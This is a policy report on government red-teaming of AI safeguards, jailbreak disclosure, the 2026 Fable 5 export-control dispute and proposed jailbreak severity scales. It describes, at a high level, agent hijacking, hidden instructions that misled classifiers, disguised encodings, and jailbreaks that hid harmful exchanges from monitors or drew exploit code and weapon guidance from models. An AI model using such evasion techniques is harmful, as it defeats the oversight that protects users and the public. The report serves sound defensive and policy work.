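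Once the engineers have reproduced the attack, they change the model, a classifier or the product around them, and the testers attack the changed system. The testers need to look for a way round the fix as well as repeat the original attack, because the developer may have blocked only its exact wording. Nobody should call the problem solved until the testers have done this, and publication should normally wait until then too.

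UK AISI and OpenAI worked in roughly this way from May 2025. OpenAI describes a loop in which the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, the company strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to the institute's findings. Because the institute tested prototypes, OpenAI could fix weaknesses before any customer used the system.

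OpenAI and Anthropic prefer this arrangement to a single test before launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) argues that outside testers need time to learn a system well enough to find its more complicated flaws, and describes daily contact during critical periods.

The drawback is that the testers gradually become part of the design effort. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies of UK AISI said of the developers in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express. A team that has spent months improving a safeguard may be reluctant to call it weak, and may have picked up its designers' assumptions. An institute with enough staff could assign the last test before release to people who took no part in the earlier rounds.

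### What the institutes found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, 12 September 2025. That July, CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. Combined with agent hijacking, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, the quickest fix described in either account.

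UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. Several of the reported weaknesses were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could enter or leave without the moderation system checking it, so testing the classifier alone would not have revealed them.

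Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The table summarises the main findings at both companies.

| Company | Finding | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two software flaws that an attacker could combine with agent hijacking | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI | Gaps that let material bypass moderation | Changes to the product's configuration |
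| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system | Monitors improved and then measured against those jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Hidden instructions that misled early classifiers | Patched |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that concealed harmful exchanges from detection | Safeguards fundamentally restructured |
| Anthropic | Requests and answers disguised in various ways | Better detection and filtering |
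| Anthropic | A weak jailbreak that an automated system turned into an effective one | Still in use to improve the safeguards that September |

One business day is fast by the standards of ordinary software. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were unusually easy to repair quickly. An engineer can locate a conventional software flaw in the code, and an attack that needs several flaws in sequence fails once the developer repairs any one of them.

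Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak rather than train a classifier to recognise that particular attack, which it decided would leave the underlying weakness in place for the next attacker. It gives no dates for the redesign or any of its other fixes. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to deal with UK AISI's reports, so we can't assume the one-day repair shows how long jailbreaks usually take to fix.

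### The access that helped

A customer usually learns only whether the system answered or blocked a request. Anthropic let the government testers see its classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell how close a blocked attempt had come to getting through. OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitor models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before reaching a verdict. Testers who read this reasoning can notice when a monitor flags a request for the wrong reason, instead of assuming from the verdict that the safeguard worked.

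Both companies also supplied models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Anthropic also shared its records of known vulnerabilities and its detailed lists of forbidden requests, so the testers didn't have to rediscover old problems or spend time trying to elicit content the company had never tried to block.

This help makes the findings easier to dispute. OpenAI points out that UK AISI had tools and information that real attackers lack, and accounts that were exempt from bans, so it could find failures that malicious users would be much less likely to encounter. That is a fair reason to treat a finding as less urgent, but a company could make the same argument against almost anything an institute reports. Testers can limit the dispute by retrying each serious attack from an ordinary account and telling the developer which ones still work.

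### Comparing the accounts

The institutes wrote very little about the collaborations. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the work, informing governments about risks and helping developers improve their systems. It acknowledges the in-depth access the companies provided and refers readers to their posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, does the same. The companies being tested therefore wrote almost all of the public record of what the government found.

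OpenAI's post even reports UK AISI's overall verdict, which was that the full moderation system became substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

UK AISI's later work is consistent with this. In November 2025 its automated attack got past GPT-5's input classifier, but only after a huge number of queries, many of which the classifier flagged. The summer's work seems to have made attacks on OpenAI's system easy to notice but still possible, so the protection depends on whether OpenAI acts on the flags.

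OpenAI discloses a timetable, a rough count of reports and a success rate for the ChatGPT Agent attack. Anthropic describes the kinds of weakness in more detail but gives no counts or rates. It also rarely separates the work of the two institutes, so a reader can't tell which of them found the jailbreak that forced the redesign. Anthropic gives no test result to support its strong claim that its detection now recognises disguised content regardless of the encoding.

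Neither company says how often the institutes got past a fix when they retested it, how many reports were still open in September, or whether anyone disagreed about what needed fixing. Everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success. The companies volunteered some embarrassing facts, such as the ChatGPT Agent attack that worked half the time, so their accounts are more credible about what went wrong than about how well the fixes held.

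### Who sets the deadline

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a less cooperative process for outside testers. They draw partly on the experience of FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which tests many developers' models before release. They write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any given report.

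The two writers attribute this to incentives. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak is bad publicity. A written record of a known danger might also help someone sue the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

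A busy or badly organised safety team would explain one unanswered email just as well as a fear of lawsuits would. Testers also benefit when their findings are rated as serious. But the complaint about deadlines doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the developer decides both how serious a problem is and how long the fix may take, outsiders have no agreed deadline for judging whether the company is late.

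A government institute gets more attention than an independent researcher, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to fix a weakness. In software security, researchers put pressure on a slow company by publishing when the agreed waiting period ends. An institute can hardly publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, and a company that feels threatened may withdraw the institute's access. The institute could still agree on a deadline with the company before testing starts, such as the one month that Clymer and colleagues suggest for dangerous weaknesses, and reserve the right to disclose only that the company missed it.

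### What software security offers

Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's usual compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, which gets a limited period to fix it, often a few months, before the researcher publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has handled cases that affect several companies. It accepts reports, helps the companies coordinate their fixes and publishes advice once the fixes are available.

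In UK AISI's post *From bugs to bypasses* (2 September 2025), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far this approach could work for jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses". They cover both bounty programmes and disclosure programmes. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, their suggestions draw on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and on UK AISI's experience helping to judge a Gray Swan contest.

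Most importantly, a developer should prepare before it invites reports. It needs mature procedures for managing security problems, or it may mishandle the reports it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the developer should review its own system and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before launching a programme. The developer should also define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier.

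The two agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. The 2025 contest produced 62,000 successful attempts, most of which must have repeated earlier ones. A developer that receives 500 versions of one jailbreak has to recognise that they share a cause, or its staff will spend their time on duplicates. The agencies also said that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

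Hosted AI models suit this system better than most software does in one respect. A developer that improves the classifier in front of a closed model protects every customer of that service at once, whereas a company that fixes ordinary software has to persuade its customers to install the update, and many delay. The developer can also search its stored conversations for anyone who used the jailbreak before the fix.

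### Where the comparison with software fails

Many jailbreaks have no simple fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its vulnerabilities are often harder to pinpoint even when they are easy to exploit. When a pupil tricks a model by posing as a teacher, an engineer can't point to a faulty line of code. The developer can make the trick less likely to work, but often can't show that the weakness is gone.

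Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and tells users to report problems through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. When they tried Google's reporting buttons and forms, they found nowhere to describe an attack method and no guarantee of a reply.

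Anthropic's experience with the institutes supports both sides, since the company patched some weaknesses but had to redesign its safeguards to deal with another. Detailed reports would be worth having even if every jailbreak needed a long-term repair, because a company can ban accounts or watch for a known attack while it works on the repair.

A jailbreak may also affect several companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than faults in one company's product. Suppose two schools buy homework tutors from different suppliers, and the teacher trick works on both. If a researcher tells only the first supplier, the trick will still work at the second school, and pupils there may learn it from the first supplier's announcement of a fix.

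Confidentiality agreements can make this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's rules apply even after a jailbreak is resolved, unless the company consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks involving hacking requires no such agreement and lets researchers report to other affected companies, which suggests that the stricter terms aren't necessary.

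Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them consistently and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would agree a limited period of secrecy and later publish statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. In July 2026, university researchers took a step towards this with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process, but the project depends on developers choosing to respond.

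Executive Order 14409 directed American agencies to create a clearinghouse as well, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). This clearinghouse is for cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether it would accept a jailbreak for biological weapons.

UK AISI already does part of this job informally, because it works with several developers and can test whether a jailbreak found on one company's model works on another's. It may need the first company's permission to share what it learned using secret details of that company's safeguards. An institute should settle this in the access agreement, before it has found anything.

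The NCSC and UK AISI left several of these problems open. They asked how developers should handle known weaknesses, how companies could cooperate on attacks that work across models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since released a common scale for hacking jailbreaks, but companies can't use a scale to work out how to repair a model.

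### Disclosing the automated attack

UK AISI faced most of these difficulties when it published its automated attack on safety classifiers, in a post dated 17 February 2026. It had told Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tested, about the attack at least six weeks earlier. By publication, both companies had replicated the attack with the institute's help and were working on defences. The institute published the general idea but withheld the code, the attack strings and significant details of the method.

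Six weeks' notice is short compared with the few months that software companies have often had, though six weeks was the minimum and the actual notice may have been longer. A longer delay would have given the companies more time to build defences, but it would not have led to a complete repair, because the institute thinks the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers. An institute that waited for a full fix to this kind of problem might never publish.

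The institute thought publication would do more good than harm. It argued that developers and companies that use classifiers for other purposes need to know that this kind of attack exists, and that they can start building the main defence it recommends, which is watching for patterns across many requests. It also argued that the central idea is natural enough for sophisticated attackers to be exploring already.

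The last argument is the hardest to check, since nobody outside those groups knows what they are working on. They learned little from the paper if the institute is right, but gained a promising direction if the institute is wrong. The institute's trial with experienced engineers suggests that withholding the details limits this risk, but a well-funded group could work on the problem for much longer than those engineers did.

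The institute mentions giving advance notice only to the companies it had tested. Other developers that rely on similar classifiers may have learned of the attack on the same day as potential attackers. An institute could reduce this problem by sending a wider group of developers a short warning that describes the defence but not the attack, though the news might leak.

### Chinese open-weight models

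CAISI handles its findings on Chinese models differently. It published comparisons that named DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, and joined UK AISI in assessing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. There appears to be no public record that either institute told any of these developers about its findings before publishing them. The institutes published their Kimi K3 findings within a week of the model's release, which left little time to discuss them privately with Moonshot AI.

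Advance notice would have achieved less for these models than for a closed one. CAISI tested DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 with public jailbreaks, so its reports gave attackers no new information about how to carry them out. The developers also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. *Policy Pulse* notes that the original developer has no control over versions that users have retrained. Companies planning to build products on the weights most needed a warning, and a public report is a good way to reach them.

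Private notice could still have helped, because a developer can improve its hosted app and its next model, and other companies that host the weights can add filters. The case for private notice is stronger for the hijacking attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically against GLM-5.2, since these were new. CAISI reported how well they worked and kept the benchmark private, which protects users from people who might copy the attacks but doesn't help Z.ai fix anything.

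The difference in treatment also means that a reader who counts published failures will overestimate the gap between American and Chinese models. When the institutes find a flaw in an American model, the developer usually has a chance to fix it, and the public may hear about it from the company months later, or never. A flaw in a Chinese model may appear in a government report with the model's name and score. CAISI's direct comparisons do show that there was a large gap in 2025.

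### Anonymous models and company reports

UK AISI has often protected developers by leaving out their names. It did this in its first results, in May 2024, and again when it compared how long it took to jailbreak two models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

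Keeping products anonymous makes companies more willing to cooperate and avoids pointing attackers towards the weakest one. The New York Times agreed for the second reason not to name the chatbot that gave UK AISI's team a recipe for anthrax. But anonymity prevents a hospital or bank from choosing the better-protected model, and it removes much of the commercial pressure on the company that did worse. An institute could get most of the benefits of both approaches by publishing the name only after the developer has had time for a fix and a retest.

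UK AISI has named more models in 2026. It named GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in its safeguard results, and in December it reported on the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Naming a model is less sensitive in a capability test than in a safeguard test, because the result doesn't show how easy the model's safeguards are to beat.

Other findings reach the public only in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer treats this as a sign that UK AISI is better at the work. But CAISI may have tested for other things, found problems it could not discuss publicly, or reported them too late for the card. The cards can't show which explanation is right,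 because developers decide what goes into them.

A system card that lists a vulnerability is therefore good evidence that the vulnerability existed, since the company had little reason to invent it, but a card that lists none is poor evidence that the model is safe. Institutes could make system cards more informative by asking, as a condition of the work, for the right to write their own paragraph in the card or to publish a short statement alongside it.

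The public learns even less from CAISI's classified tests. The centre can tell a developer whatever the company's cleared staff are allowed to know. That may be enough to fix the problem, but customers won't find out it existed.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, first reported this the week after the president signed Executive Order 14409. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and would apply while agencies carried out the executive order.

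CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, according to the Journal, while OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role. The White House had already told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not explain why the reports had to stop.

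The halt was only partial. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and the joint note on Kimi K3 followed later that month. Both concern Chinese models, so officials may have exempted foreign products or never meant the halt to cover them. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research.

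The government's new testing framework is also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that outsiders could not tell what standards companies were being asked to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part, so a company whose model did badly could say nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

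### How much secrecy is justified

Supporters of secrecy can argue that the tests are useful to the government because other countries don't know the results. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, makes a version of this argument in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He thinks the framework's main benefit is early warning of what new models can do in attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

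Albergotti concedes that no one would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, and that a secret process doesn't inspire confidence. His argument for secrecy also fits capability results much better than safeguard results. A rival government might learn something valuable from a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks, but it would learn very little from a statement that a company had fixed a jailbreak.

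Critics of the current American approach object mainly to the secrecy of the rules. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CBS News that the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly.

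In August, five Democratic senators added a commercial argument when they asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their warning that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models, because nobody can predict when an American one will become unavailable. The senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, a format that would work equally well for test results.

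The critics have the better case on rules and outcomes. Publishing the standard a model had to meet, the date of the test and whether the model passed would barely help an attacker. A working jailbreak should stay private, and so should the questions that show which steps experts consider crucial to a weapon. UK AISI has published results on named models while withholding its attacks, and CAISI did much the same until June.

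When to publish is less clear. Announcing that testers have broken a model may encourage others to try before the fix is ready, which is a good reason for a short delay. An indefinite delay is harder to defend, because it eventually protects only the developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing each company's repair times, which would be a practical way to distinguish short delays from indefinite ones. Neither institute appears to publish these figures, although both could start with the reports they have already sent.

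## Judging how serious a reported jailbreak is

Governments also have to deal with jailbreaks that other people find. Officials may have only hours to decide whether a reported jailbreak is a minor flaw or an emergency, and the reporter, the developer and the government's own testers may all describe it differently. The US government faced this problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and its response took the model off the market for nearly three weeks.

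### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

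Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

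The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

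Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the two sides disputed

On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

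David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious.

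Anthropic and Sacks could both be accurate, because Anthropic was describing what Amazon had got out of the model, while Sacks was describing what the safeguards were meant to hold back. Even if a jailbreak has produced only limited output, officials still have to find out whether the same method would produce more. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that officials also had a good reason to worry, since Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without these safeguards.

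Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code. When the company disclosed the code on 30 June, it still described the whole finding as routine defensive work. That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July list of blocked activities, which includes exploit development in its "high-risk" category. However, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

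Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. Her expertise makes this useful evidence, but Anthropic gave her the report.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined when officials asked him to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat.

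The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised Politico's reporting, says that Amodei asked for more time and information and would not commit to taking Fable 5 down. The accounts are compatible here, because officials wanted the model withdrawn at once and Anthropic wanted more evidence first. The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak is weaker. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, which Anthropic built over the following two weeks.

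The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign customer that it said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

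If these reports are right, even a perfect assessment of the jailbreak might not have changed the decision. A government should state which risk its order addresses, because a company can patch a jailbreak without resolving the government's distrust of a customer.

### What government testers contributed

Anthropic says the US government and UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. There is no public sign that UK AISI's jailbreak for single hacking questions influenced the order.

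According to The AI Daily Brief, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof" during Friday's calls. This second-hand account doesn't show whether the NSA ran the attack itself or only read Amazon's report. The agency had about a day between Jassy's call and the order, which is enough time to repeat a simple attack but not to study what else the attack might get the model to release.

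According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published anything about these tests, and officials had told it that month to stop publishing its assessments. If Anthropic reports the verdict correctly, it counts against the order, because the government had forced a model off the market while its own testers thought highly of the safeguards.

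The tests probably helped end the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. But no agency has said what it tested or what result it required.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure covers only this one technique. At exactly 99%, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the tries were independent. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but in its post Anthropic attributes only the general verdict to CAISI. The new classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging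 more often.

UK AISI seems to have had no role while the order was in force. The ban on foreign nationals would have covered most of its staff, so the order shut out one of the few teams that already knew how to attack Fable 5.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Without an agreed measure of severity, the two sides had no common way to argue about the finding. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

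- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
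- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once someone has it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total to a level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If each extra point triples the risk, for example, two more points for breadth and one for discoverability make the jailbreak 27 times as risky (3 × 3 × 3). But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, so the draft rates any jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain as CJS-0, regardless of its scores on the other axes.

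An assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In its hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would score well above 0 for capability gain, and the assessor would go on to the other axes. Even if the technique worked for nothing else, the assessor could raise the level because the model had found a new and critical flaw in such widely used software.

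Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the later attacker could have got it elsewhere.

This moving baseline suits decisions about a single model, because withdrawing Fable 5, for example, does little good if attackers can get the same help from Kimi K2.7. But it also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the score of a jailbreak on another company's model. The fixed 2023 baseline that Anthropic uses for biological and similar weapons avoids this problem. A government could ask for scores against both baselines, using the moving one to decide how to respond to a report and the fixed one to track whether AI models as a group are becoming more dangerous.

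The Log4Shell example also shows that a score can mislead, because it reflects only what people have tested. A jailbreak tested only on an old, famous flaw will score 0, even if it would also make the model reveal flaws that nobody else can find.

### Two other scales

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. The paper proposes that the government judge jailbreaks by four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, the most distinctive of the four, describes whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. CNAS gives no scores and no formula for combining the criteria.

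In November the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four components from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers hacking and uses a moving baseline. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

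| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add to existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks does it work for? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Does it work on long agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
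| How easily can attackers get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Overall result | Level 0 to 4 | No formula | Low to critical |

The scales would often agree on extreme cases, but not on these:

Anthropic and the Forum would give their lowest rating to a public jailbreak that yields only easily found information, however widely it spread. Under CNAS's approach, the same jailbreak would rank low on unlocks but high on universality and diffusion, and an official could reasonably treat it as a moderate problem. *Quantifying the Unruly* explains an older scale from the bug bounty programme 0DIN. That scale rates a jailbreak higher if it works on many companies' models, and it doesn't consider what existing tools already provide, so it could rate this jailbreak as severe.

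Suppose a government team with special access finds a jailbreak that makes an agent break into a company's network from start to finish, and the team keeps it secret. The jailbreak would fall in the top category on CNAS's depth axis. The two industry scales would give it a lower rating because it is hard to discover, although it could become an emergency the day it leaked.

The Forum gives its top score for capability gain only to jailbreaks that release about as much ability as the model has without safeguards. Anthropic's top score requires only expert-level help. A jailbreak that releases half the abilities of a very strong model such as Mythos might therefore get the top score from Anthropic but not from the Forum.

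Assessors who use the same scale may still disagree. If one assessor scores each of the Forum's four components one point higher than another does, their totals will differ by 4 out of a possible 12. An agency could check how reliable a scale is by having two assessors score each jailbreak separately and publishing both scores.

None of the scales would have settled the Fable 5 dispute without more evidence. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak added nothing to existing tools, so it would be CJS-0. According to Sacks, it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, and since it was also easy to use, it could have scored near the top. But a scale would have narrowed the argument to whether the technique could unlock any ability that weaker models lacked, which testers can answer.

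### Who does the scoring

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how serious a jailbreak is judged to be. It drafted its scale just after it lost its best product because of a jailbreak, and that jailbreak scores 0 on the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this criticism, though it agrees with the company that the jailbreak was minor. The Forum isn't clearly more independent, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

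The security newsletter Resilient Cyber would rather hand control of the scale to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a scale for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author helped to found that project and admits to being biased. The project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also of the NSA and NIST.

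Other people's motives need the same scrutiny. Amazon's warning is more credible because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet. The administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. The NSA reviewed the jailbreak and, according to the Financial Times, also used Mythos for its own cyberattacks. That gave it expertise, but also a reason to want the model kept from others.

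Independent reproduction would make all these motives matter less. Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An outside team could check how many tries the weaker models needed and whether anyone had pointed them to the right part of the code. More importantly, it could try the same technique on vulnerabilities that are harder to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the only comparison it describes uses the vulnerabilities Amazon had found.

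A good test would start with, say, 30 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and widely available models can't. The team would then use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 to see how many of them it finds. If it found ten, Sacks would have been largely right. If it found none, Anthropic's description would look much more reasonable, though the true rate for similar flaws could still be as high as about 10%. The government already had access to experts and probably to both models, so it could have had a first answer within days.

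### A standing process for reports

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. For each report, they would reproduce the attack and variations on it, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

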